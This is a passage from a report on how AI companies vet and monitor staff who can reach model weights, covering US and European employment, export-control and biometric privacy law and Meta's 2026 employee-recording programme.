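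The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to use lie detectors on applicants or staff. One exception lets an employer test an employee while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to what went missing and the employer reasonably suspects them. Even then, the employer cannot dismiss someone on the test result alone. The Act's exemption for government agencies such as the CIA does not allow Anthropic to test people it recruits from them.

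The ban does little to weaken companies' security. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people that included 10 spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If examiners set the test to flag only about 40 innocent people, eight of the spies would pass. Either way, most of the people flagged are innocent because spies are so rare, and behaviour analytics has the same problem.

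### What a security clearance adds

A US security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information. Applicants list their relatives, debts, foreign contacts and travel on a form, and lying on it is a crime. Investigators interview people who know the applicant and search government files that companies can't access. People with clearances must report foreign travel and contacts, and the government automatically keeps checking their criminal and financial records.

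The searches of government files are the most valuable addition, because the FBI may already know, when the company does not, that a helpful consultant with good references works for a foreign intelligence service.

Companies cannot grant security clearances because classified information belongs to the government. They can only sponsor employees who need that information for government work. Model weights are usually privately owned and unclassified, so most AI researchers have no way to apply. The government also gives clearances only to US citizens, with limited exceptions.

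A clearance does not guarantee loyalty either. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, while short of money. Checks at hiring could not have caught this, because he had not yet planned it. He later passed two lie-detector tests and paid $540,000 in cash for a house, far more than his salary could explain, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. His case is a good argument for checking employees' finances throughout their careers, provided somebody acts on the findings.

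### Nationality and export controls

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people differently because of their national origin. It has an exception for jobs where a federal statute or presidential order imposes national-security requirements, but an AI company's own worries about spying don't qualify. A security team that questioned only Chinese-born engineers about relatives abroad would take a serious legal risk. It could instead ask everyone with access to the weights the same questions.

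A second law, the Immigration and Nationality Act, generally bars employers from preferring citizens over refugees and most people who recently got green cards, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. People on temporary work visas don't have this protection, though Title VII still covers them.

Because of export controls, an American company with controlled technology has to ask about citizenship and immigration status, which it should otherwise avoid. If it shows that technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence. General Motors combined its export check with the check that new employees may legally work in the United States. In 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had demanded unnecessary documents from green-card holders. It is safer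 to keep the two checks separate and use the answers about citizenship only to decide whether the company needs a licence.

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted foreign employees' access to a frontier AI company's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that the order did not exempt citizens of allied countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it could not easily sort its users by nationality.

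Which staff would lose access depends on whom the order counts as foreign. Anthropic described it as covering "foreign nationals", but Mayer Brown uses the term "foreign person", which in export law normally excludes green-card holders. Under that definition, a Canadian engineer on a work visa would lose access to a model they had helped to build, while a Canadian colleague with a green card could keep using it.

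Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented and reported doubts about whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining them. The episode may still have a lasting effect on hiring. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* tells companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company that fears another such order also has a reason to favor citizens for its most sensitive jobs, although doing so would be illegal in many cases.

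### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

The US military has vetted people who work with nuclear weapons under its Personnel Reliability Program since the 1960s. It covers people because of their jobs, from those who could help launch a weapon or know how one works to those who guard weapons or have more limited access.

Before someone starts, an official, usually their commander, reviews their security investigation, medical records and work record, and interviews them. After that, the person, their colleagues, their supervisors and medical staff must report anything that could affect the person's reliability, such as heavy drinking, a large debt, a divorce or a new medicine.

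The official can suspend someone from nuclear duties immediately. The problem is often temporary, such as a week on strong painkillers, and the person then goes back to work. In more serious cases the official withdraws the certification. The person receives the reasons in writing and can respond, and a more senior officer reviews the decision. The person can return if the cause has gone. The rules describe removal as a safety measure rather than a punishment, though it can damage a career.

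In the mid-1970s the programme removed about 5,000 of roughly 120,000 people a year, or about 4 per cent. Drug abuse was the most common single reason. Nobody knows how many of them would have caused harm, because no comparable group was kept in their jobs. The figures show that the programme mostly found people who were unwell, careless or in trouble, but not that it can find spies.

Screening also depends on colleagues who are willing to report one another. In 2014 the Air Force implicated about 90 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in cheating on proficiency tests, or knowing about it and not reporting it. All of them had passed the reliability checks, and investigators discovered the cheating only while looking into drug use.

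AI companies could copy the quick, reversible suspension. If an engineer reports that a foreign official has threatened their parents, the company could call the FBI and suspend the engineer's access to the weights for a month, while still paying their salary and giving them other work. People are much more likely to report pressure if doing so doesn't end their career.

Medical screening would be hard to adopt at AI companies. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a private employer cannot ask about disabilities before offering a job, and can require medical examinations of existing staff only for reasons closely connected to the work. An engineer who expects a manager to read their psychiatric records may also avoid treatment, which would make the company less safe.

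Commercial nuclear power stations are a closer comparison because private companies run them. Federal rules require operators to check the identity, work history, credit and criminal record of anyone who can enter protected areas alone, and to arrange a psychological assessment. Operators must also train staff to notice worrying behaviour, and they must let people challenge a refusal. Foreign citizens can pass these checks. Congress could require similar checks for access to the most dangerous model weights without making every researcher get a clearance.

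### Travel restrictions in China

China restricts some AI staff much more directly. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. The next month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because its parent company was holding their passports. According to the Financial Times, officials barred two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving China in March 2026 while they reviewed its sale to Meta.

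These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and they describe measures ranging from advice to an outright ban. But the measures share a rationale. Egress limits cannot stop researchers from taking their ideas abroad, so the surest way to keep those ideas in the country is to keep the researchers there.

A travel ban also protects staff from arrest or recruitment abroad, which was reportedly among the Chinese government's concerns. But researchers miss conferences and the chance to work elsewhere, and ambitious ones may leave before the rules apply to them. American companies cannot stop anyone from leaving the country, but they can restrict what travellers can access from abroad, as Google did automatically for staff in China.

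### Requiring vetting by law

Pressure on US companies to do more has grown. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, Deeks and Eichensehr (2026) argue that Congress should identify other key companies that are at risk of espionage without realising it, and push them to improve their defences.

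Their article responds to the scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at another company whom US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China denies this, and Jensen Huang has told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy. He lost his post, but Nvidia's board, which does not think anyone compromised company secrets, has since reinstated him. Checks on recruits would not have covered this relationship. A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu (虎嗅网) said that security teams have no veto over executives, so a vetting law that excluded executives would leave a large gap.

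The case against broad vetting is that US AI companies depend heavily on people born abroad. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose work was accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at US institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens, but requiring security clearances would shut out many of the rest and might send them to a competitor.

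Suspicion alone can drive people away. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which several prosecutions of academics collapsed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country.

Foreign birth carries some information about risk. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people who spied on the United States or committed related crimes between 1990 and 2019. At least 583 of them, or 39 per cent, were foreign-born, a much larger share than in the population. But 890 were born in the United States, so a company that screened only immigrants would have missed most of them. Screening only people from one country would miss even more. AI companies face spying by Russia,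 Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

A mistaken suspicion also harms a foreign employee more. Someone who loses a job while on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. An American colleague fired by mistake would only have to find another job.

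The most defensible law would be narrow. It would cover everyone who can copy the weights of the most capable models, including executives, regardless of nationality. Under RAND's highest cap on that access, this would be about 100 people at each company. The government would check its own files on them, which companies cannot do themselves. The law would give anyone who is turned down written reasons and an independent appeal.

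This requires a government willing to help. IANS also reports that the Trump administration has disbanded a federal strike force against technology theft. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided. If the government will not share what it knows, compulsory vetting would mostly add paperwork to checks companies can already make, and companies would get more protection from reducing the number of people who can copy the weights.

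## Laws on biometric and electronic monitoring at work

A frontier AI company in California, Illinois, London or Paris can put a fingerprint reader on the door of a room where staff can access model weights. In Europe it has to show that it needs the fingerprints, whereas in the United States it mostly has to tell staff that it is taking them. The rules differ especially when the company also uses the reader to record when people arrive at work, which France forbids and Illinois allows on almost the same terms as controlling the door.

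### Necessity and consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including an engineer's badge times and download logs as well as their fingerprints. Britain kept almost the same text after leaving the EU.

An employer needs a legal ground for using data collected by monitoring staff. For security monitoring, it usually relies on its "legitimate interests", such as preventing theft. The monitoring must be necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same result. The interest must also outweigh the intrusion on staff.

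Logging each time somebody opens the weights should pass this test easily, because the company could hardly investigate a theft without a log. Recording every employee's keystrokes to protect them would be much harder to justify, since most employees cannot access the weights. Least privilege therefore also helps a company legally, because the company can explain why it monitors the few people with access more closely than everyone else.

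In December 2024 the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, fined a real estate company €40,000 for monitoring its employees excessively. The company's software counted employees as idle after a few minutes without typing or moving the mouse, and it took regular screenshots. Botchorichvili explains in *France* that the CNIL does not accept remote working as a justification for permanent surveillance.

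The rules on biometrics are stricter. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, and a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The two that matter most at work are explicit consent and necessity under employment law. Member states can also set their own conditions for biometrics, as France has done. A badge photograph counts as biometric data under the GDPR only when software measures the face to recognise it.

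A consent form signed by every recruit may not be valid, because consent counts only if the person can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it, and few employees would risk annoying their employer. BCLP's *Watching employers watching their workers* explains that, under British guidance, consent is unlikely to be valid at work for this reason. The guidance makes an exception for biometric doors if staff can choose another way in.

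A company that breaks the GDPR's main rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for monitoring staff have been far smaller. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists employee monitoring among the main subjects of its sanctions in 2025. Its fines that year came to almost €487 million, but two fines over cookies, against Google and Shein, made up €475 million of that, leaving about €12 million for all other cases. An order to switch off a monitoring system is probably a bigger threat to a large AI company than a fine.

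The EU may relax the biometric rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for confirming someone's identity when that person alone controls the biometric data or the means of checking it. A fingerprint template stored only on the employee's card seems to fit this exception. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the proposal was still stalled on 1 July 2026 after disagreement among governments delayed a vote.

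### The order against Serco Leisure

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in Britain, began using face scans in 2017 to record when staff started and finished work. It eventually did this at 38 centres, two of which also scanned fingerprints. *Enforcement Notice* (2024), from Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), put the number of people affected at 2,283 and the number of scans at about 7 million.

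The investigation began after an ICO employee happened to notice a scanner at a leisure centre in December 2019. Serco had received only one complaint from staff and the ICO another, despite the large number of people involved, but the ICO thought employees were unlikely to feel able to object. Serco's written procedures warned that refusing to enrol could lead to disciplinary action. When one employee complained, Serco offered a meeting with the software supplier and told the person they would have to use the system.

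Serco said it chose biometrics because a minority of staff had abused paper sign-in sheets and employees at one centre had shared their cards and left them in communal areas. It also argued that no other technology could eliminate "buddy punching", where one employee clocks in for another. The scanner kept an encrypted map of each face, deleted the image it took at each scan, and sent only a staff number, time and location to the server.

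The ICO's main objection was that Serco did not need face scans. Serco gave no figures for how many people had cheated, and it had not shown why it couldn't discipline those who did. Cards, fobs or sign-in sheets would record hours with less intrusion. An AI company making the same argument could cite Linwei Ding, whose colleague scanned his badge at Google, but one false badge record would be weak grounds for taking thousands of people's fingerprints to record their hours.

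Serco said it needed the scans to fulfil employment contracts, pay people correctly and comply with employment law, and did not rely on consent. The ICO accepted that an employer may have to record hours, but not that it has to scan faces to do so. Serco also did not identify the relevant employment laws until late in the investigation, and had not written a policy document that British law requires for the employment-law exception.

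In February 2024 the ICO told Serco to stop scanning staff within three months and to destroy all the data it had no legal duty to keep. It issued nine notices, to Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven community trusts (ICO, 2024). The notices imposed no fine, though ignoring one could have led to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of turnover. Serco said it would comply. The order came more than four years after an ICO employee spotted the scanner, so staff had little protection in the meantime.

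The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since slightly relaxed British law on security monitoring. A company whose monitoring is necessary to prevent or detect crime no longer has to weigh its interest against the intrusion on staff. It must still show that the monitoring is necessary, and it still needs an exception to use biometrics.

### Reading staff messages

In 2007 a company in Bucharest secretly recorded the messages that one of its engineers, Bogdan Bărbulescu, sent from a chat account he had opened to answer customers. The 45-page transcript included conversations with his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use of its computers.

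Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, but in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that they had failed to protect his private life. The court wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* sets out what national judges should consider when an employer has monitored an employee's messages. They should establish whether the employer told staff in advance that it might monitor their messages and what the monitoring would involve. They should also consider how long the monitoring lasted, how many people saw the results, and how far it went, since recording who wrote to whom is less intrusive than reading the messages. The employer needs a legitimate reason for monitoring, and a stronger one for reading the content. Judges should then consider whether a less intrusive method would have worked,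 what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards were in place. In particular, the safeguards should prevent the employer from reading the content unless it has warned staff that it might.

The test applies in Britain as well as the EU, because Britain is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. If OpenAI had searched staff questions to its internal AI tool in London, its case under the test would look fairly strong, because it had already found the recorder. The company would still have had to tell staff beforehand that it kept their questions and might read them.

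Anthropic's automatic review of its AI agents' work would be harder to assess. Models read the content of many exchanges before anyone suspects an employee, which counts against the review. In its favor, few of those exchanges reach human researchers, and the review is aimed at the agents. An employer that used the same records to evaluate its engineers would have a much weaker case.

### The AI Act

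The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since 2 February 2025. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission said a school may not use such a system to measure pupils' attention, so an employer that used one to measure its engineers' attention would probably break the law too. The ban doesn't cover software that judges mood only from the words of a chat message, because words are not biometric data, but the GDPR still applies to such software.

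The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The ban does not cover systems that detect a driver's fatigue, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The European Commission reads "safety" as the protection of life and health, not the protection of property from theft or fraud. An AI company in Paris therefore could not use a camera to detect nervous faces among people leaving the room where model weights are stored, even if only to catch thieves. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

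Other systems are legal but "high-risk". At work these include AI that helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, assigns tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance and behaviour. Behaviour analytics that scores individual employees may well be high-risk, although a company could argue that it detects security incidents rather than evaluating employees. A fingerprint lock is not high-risk, because the Act's list excludes biometric systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

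An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives about a high-risk system before using it. It must also assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Whoever builds the system has heavier duties, including managing its risks, checking its data and documenting how it works. A frontier AI company that used its own model to build a system for monitoring its staff would have both sets of duties.

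These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. For the systems listed in the Act's third annex, which include those used in employment, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies that the delay is not a general pause. The ban on inferring emotions and the GDPR both remain in force.

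### US wiretap and notice laws

The United States has no general privacy law for employees. The federal wiretap law, which Congress updated for email in 1986, prohibits intercepting calls and messages in transit. It also covers hidden microphones like the one found at OpenAI. Its exceptions allow employers to do a lot of monitoring.

An employer may monitor a message if a participant in the conversation has agreed, and signing a monitoring policy usually counts as agreement. It may also use telephone or network equipment to listen in the ordinary course of its business. A company that provides the email or chat system may intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect its property, and a related law lets it read messages stored on that system.

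Courts have set some limits on monitoring. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that an employee's consent to monitoring of her sales calls did not cover a personal call, which her employer could listen to only long enough to learn that it was personal. Employers also may not normally use a saved password to open an employee's private email account, because the messages are stored on another company's system.

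An AI company may run the chatbot that its employees and their families use at home. If courts treat a chatbot as a communications service, the exception for providers in federal law might let the company search those private conversations too. The company's own privacy promises and state law could still forbid it.

A few US states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. In New York, a private employer must give new staff written notice that it may monitor their calls, email and internet use, get them to acknowledge it, and post the notice where staff can easily see it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. The fines are trivial for an AI company. New York's start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third offence.

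New York's labour law is much stricter on fingerprints. It forbids employers to require them as a condition of employment unless another law provides otherwise. Using a fingerprint door lock in Manhattan would therefore have to be voluntary, as in London.

Federal labour law, covered in the next section, separately restricts monitoring that interferes with workers' right to organise. Whistleblower laws also affect how an employer may use what it finds.

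### Illinois

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) is the best-known American law on biometrics, largely because employees can enforce it themselves. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, but not ordinary photographs. Before collecting any of these, a company must say in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it, and then get a written release.

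In employment, Illinois's biometric privacy law defines the required release as one signed "as a condition of employment". A company in Chicago can therefore refuse to hire an engineer who won't sign, whereas European law would treat consent given under those conditions as invalid. The Illinois law protects staff from secret or careless collection, but doesn't give them a right to refuse to provide their fingerprints and still keep their job.

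The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. It has to destroy a fingerprint template once the original purpose has ended or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. If the template is used to unlock the weights room, that purpose would seem to end when the engineer loses access.

An employee can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that people can sue without showing actual harm, and in 2023 it ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. If 100 people who hadn't signed a release each passed through the door four times a day for 250 days, those 100,000 scans could have led to claims of $100 million for negligence alone.

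Illinois changed the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same fingerprint by the same method. This reduces the claims in the example to $100,000 for negligence or $500,000 for recklessness. A frontier AI company can easily afford that, but it still has reason to get the signatures, because doing so costs almost nothing and lawyers can bring claims for a whole workforce at once.

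Since January 2026, Illinois employers have also had to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline or dismissal. This rule could affect a company that lets behaviour analytics influence whom it suspends, even if it collects no biometrics.

### California and recent state changes

California's Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees, applicants and contractors since January 2023. A company does not need their consent to take fingerprints, but it must tell them what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps it. The data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the stated purpose. Staff can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and the company may not punish them for asking, though it can refuse to delete data it needs for security.

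The California Consumer Privacy Act's necessity requirement is worded similarly to European law, but employees have much less power to enforce it than in Europe. Only the state can act against a company for collecting too much data or giving poor notice. Employees can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches, for roughly $100 to $800 each unless they prove greater losses.

A security team could unknowingly break two other California laws. One requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anybody records it, so an employer that records calls needs the consent of the customer as well as the employee. An older law makes it a crime to require fingerprints from staff as a condition of employment in order to pass them to a third party that could use them to the employee's detriment. A company should therefore be careful about letting the supplier of its door system hold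 employees' fingerprint templates.

Since January 2026, California companies have had to assess the risks before they start using sensitive data such as fingerprints, or using automated systems to infer traits such as work performance from systematic observation of staff. From January 2027, companies that let software largely replace human judgement in decisions such as promotion or dismissal must tell staff beforehand, explain how it is used and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The 2027 duties do not apply if a person with real authority reviews the software's output and makes the decision.

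California's No Robo Bosses Act would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad and would apply even to harmless tools.

Since July 2025, Colorado law has allowed employers to make consent to biometrics a condition of the job only for certain purposes. These include opening secure rooms and recording the start and end of the working day, but not tracking an employee's location. This gives companies clearer guidance than California's general test of proportionality, though it allows employers to record attendance with biometrics, which the ICO stopped Serco from doing.

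### One fingerprint door in four places

Suppose a company has a room from which 100 approved people can access model weights. Each has a card, and a reader at the door compares their finger with a stored template, as described in the section on OpenAI's closed projects. The company later decides to use the same reader to record working hours.

| Place | Door to the weights room | Recording attendance |
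|---|---|---|
| California | Notice and a risk assessment; no consent needed | New notice; the company should show that fingerprints are proportionate |
| Illinois | Public deletion policy, written notice and a signed release, which can be compulsory | The same steps, with attendance named as a purpose |
| London | Impact assessment, explicit consent and another way in for anyone who refuses | Possible if truly voluntary; compulsory scans would repeat Serco's mistake |
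| Paris | Documented need, impact assessment and normally a template on the employee's card; no consent needed | Forbidden; the company can use an ordinary badge |

In London, the company would start with a written assessment of the risks to staff. The ICO's *Can we use biometric data for time and access control and monitoring?* says that a biometric door without an alternative is likely to be very hard to justify. Swipe cards or PINs would be acceptable alternatives, and people who choose them must not be worse off. For a room that holds model weights, however, accepting a swipe card alone would remove much of the benefit of a fingerprint reader, because an impostor could use a stolen card instead. Having a guard compare the person's face with a photograph would be better, although the company would have to make sure that people who choose this option don't wait much longer.

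The same guidance allows a fingerprint system that also records hours for payroll, as long as staff can freely choose to use a card instead. Serco's system failed partly because employees had no such choice. But if many staff choose the card, the system no longer prevents them from clocking in for each other, so the company has little reason to buy it.

France regulates biometrics at work through binding rules, issued by the CNIL in 2019, rather than through consent. According to the employment-law site LégiSocial, the rules permit biometrics only for controlling access to places that the company has identified as restricted and to particular work devices and software. The company must explain in writing why badges or passwords are not secure enough. The law firm Proskauer lists confidential materials among the circumstances that can justify biometrics, so a room with model weights has a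 good chance of qualifying.

The French rules also govern where the biometric template is stored. *Règlement biométrie au travail* (Netter, 2019) describes three options: the employee's card, a database that only the employee's own secret, such as a PIN, can unlock, and an ordinary central database. The company must choose the least intrusive option that works. Netter thinks a card will do in the overwhelming majority of cases. The exceptions are places like operating theatres and chip factories, where a badge could bring in contamination. That reason doesn't apply to a room of researchers.

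Netter also criticises the rule that a company must consult the CNIL only if its own assessment finds that a high risk remains, because a company that underestimates the risk may never ask. He would have preferred the regulator to examine every central database of templates before a company switches it on. These reviews would be slow, but few companies should need a central database.

Employees in France have less freedom to refuse a fingerprint reader than those in the UK, because a French company that has proved it needs the reader does not have to offer a card to everyone who objects. It must still provide another way in for people whose fingerprints the reader cannot scan, and for times when the reader breaks down. However, French staff get firmer limits on the system. According to the CNIL (2018), the company must delete an employee's fingerprint template as soon as they leave, and must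 inform or consult staff representatives before installing the reader.

The CNIL considers biometrics disproportionate for tracking attendance, however well the company protects the data. According to the CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2018-009 du 6 septembre 2018* (2018), its president gave one company three months to stop checking working hours by fingerprint and delete the data it had collected. The CNIL later fined the company €10,000.

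In the two American states, the change of purpose mainly means more paperwork. An Illinois company whose release mentions only security would need a new one, because the law requires the release to state the specific purpose. A California company would have to update its notice. California's new rules may treat attendance more leniently than security, since they exempt a company from the risk assessment if it uses sensitive data solely to administer pay.

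The door's records also show when people arrive, whether or not the company calls this attendance monitoring. The CNIL says employers must delete access records after three months but keep records of working time for five years. Three months is short for an investigation. Google went back 19 months through Ding's network history, and a company in Paris would have deleted most of its door records for such a period. It could copy the records relevant to a particular case before they expire, but only if it already suspected something.

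A manager who opens the entry records to see whether an engineer came in late is using them to monitor attendance, even if the company installed the door reader for security. The simplest protection is to give only the security team access to these records and to log every time someone views them.

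## Meta's recording of keystrokes and screens

In April 2026 Meta began recording its US employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train AI agents, and promised to use the recordings for nothing else. It suspended the programme two months later, after an engineer discovered that anyone in the company could read the data. Employees have since alleged in court that Meta used monitoring data in deciding whom to lay off, which Meta denies.

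### The Model Capability Initiative

Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a research scientist announced it in an internal memo on 21 April, explaining that Meta's models had trouble with simple computer tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts. A day earlier, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had told staff that he wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them.

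AI companies have plenty of text and code to train on, but few records of how people use a computer. A recording shows what was on the screen and what the person did next. In the simplest training method, the model learns to predict the next action from what is on the screen. If an employee opens an expense form, clicks the empty "Department" menu and picks "Research", each click becomes a training example.

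Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave another reason for using the company's own staff. In leaked audio quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he said that AI models learn from watching "really smart people" and that Meta's employees were more intelligent on average than the contractors it could hire. That may be a reason to record employees, but it doesn't explain why Meta made the recording compulsory when it could have paid volunteers.

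Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported in May that MCI covered more than 200 apps and websites. These included Google, LinkedIn, GitHub and Slack, according to RTÉ. Some employees complained that the software used up their monthly home internet allowance within days.

One employee analysed MCI's log files and concluded that Meta had added the tool to its existing data-security software. This gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, copied text and the times when a laptop went to sleep or woke up. She also found that MCI stored this data unencrypted. Other employees replicated her analysis, but Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" without addressing the details. Her post about the analysis later disappeared, and Meta would not say whether it had removed it.

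Meta did not install MCI on computers in Europe, where privacy law is much stricter. However, Meta acknowledged in a document for staff that if a colleague in Dublin emailed someone in California, MCI could record the message on the Californian's screen. Meta told the Irish privacy regulator that European employees' data was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB replied that people had written those messages to do their jobs, and that feeding them into an AI model was incompatible with that purpose.

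Meta's main promise was to use the data only to train models, never to assess employees' performance. It also promised safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not specify what it would exclude. Landymore reports in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* that Bosworth assured staff the data would be "tightly controlled".

Meta also said it would separate the recordings from information identifying the employee, so it could not look up or delete one person's data. This gave staff little anonymity, because a picture of someone's inbox usually shows their name. It also gave Meta a reason to refuse deletion requests.

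### Protest, concessions and suspension

When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that he also advised people worried about MCI's access to Gmail not to check personal email on their work computers. That would not have helped an employee who had to send the company a visa document or a doctor's note. Staff feared that MCI would record these, along with passwords and credit card details.

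Many employees also thought they were training their replacements. In the week of the announcement, Meta confirmed plans to lay off about 8,000 people, or 10 per cent of its workforce. Recordings of whole working days show far more than how to use a dropdown menu, a skill that would not by itself let an agent replace an engineer. The employee who analysed the logs thought an AI could learn from them which option to choose, where to paste a document and what to do next.

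On 12 May, flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in meeting rooms, in toilets and on vending machines at several US offices, according to TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). The flyers directed staff to a petition against MCI. The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later more than 1,800, which was between 2 and 3 per cent of Meta's staff worldwide. This share probably understates the opposition, since many employees were waiting to hear whether they would lose their jobs.

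In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reported that only some staff could request full exemptions. These included remote workers with limited internet connections and people who handled sensitive material, according to People Matters. Employees who only objected to the recording still had to accept it for most of the day, although Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* described the changes as a way out for anyone who did not want to take part.

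On 22 June an engineer issued a security notice warning that MCI data in 45,000 database tables was open to everyone at Meta. The tables contained private conversations, performance data and the full text of prompts to AI tools. One employee said they also contained tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0, the most severe, to 5. Bosworth admitted that the programme had not met the standards set in its own privacy review.

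TNW's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reported that Meta paused MCI the same day, though it could not immediately stop the recording on every laptop. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. A former employee who had campaigned against MCI complained in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* that management "doubled down" when workers warned of the risks. The petition had specifically mentioned the danger of a breach.

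In mid-September the programme was still suspended, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said that it had not permanently cancelled MCI, but that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. The company did not say whether it had already trained models on the recordings. No restart or cancellation appears to have become public by early December.

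### The lawsuit over layoffs

On 13 July, 26 people whom Meta had selected for layoffs sued the company in federal court in California. All had taken or sought protected leave, or requested disability accommodations. They allege that Meta used several AI systems to rank staff. One allegedly produced a productivity score from keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, according to Wiessner of Reuters. Others allegedly counted how much each person used AI.

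The plaintiffs say that Meta kept scoring people while they were on leave, which lowered their rankings. Suppose two engineers each earn 100 points for each month they work, but one takes three months of parental leave. After six months, that engineer has 300 points and the other has 600, although they work equally fast. Dividing by the months worked would give both 100. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains that US law forbids employers from counting family and medical leave against someone. Ranking people by the uncorrected totals could therefore be illegal even if nobody intended to disadvantage parents.

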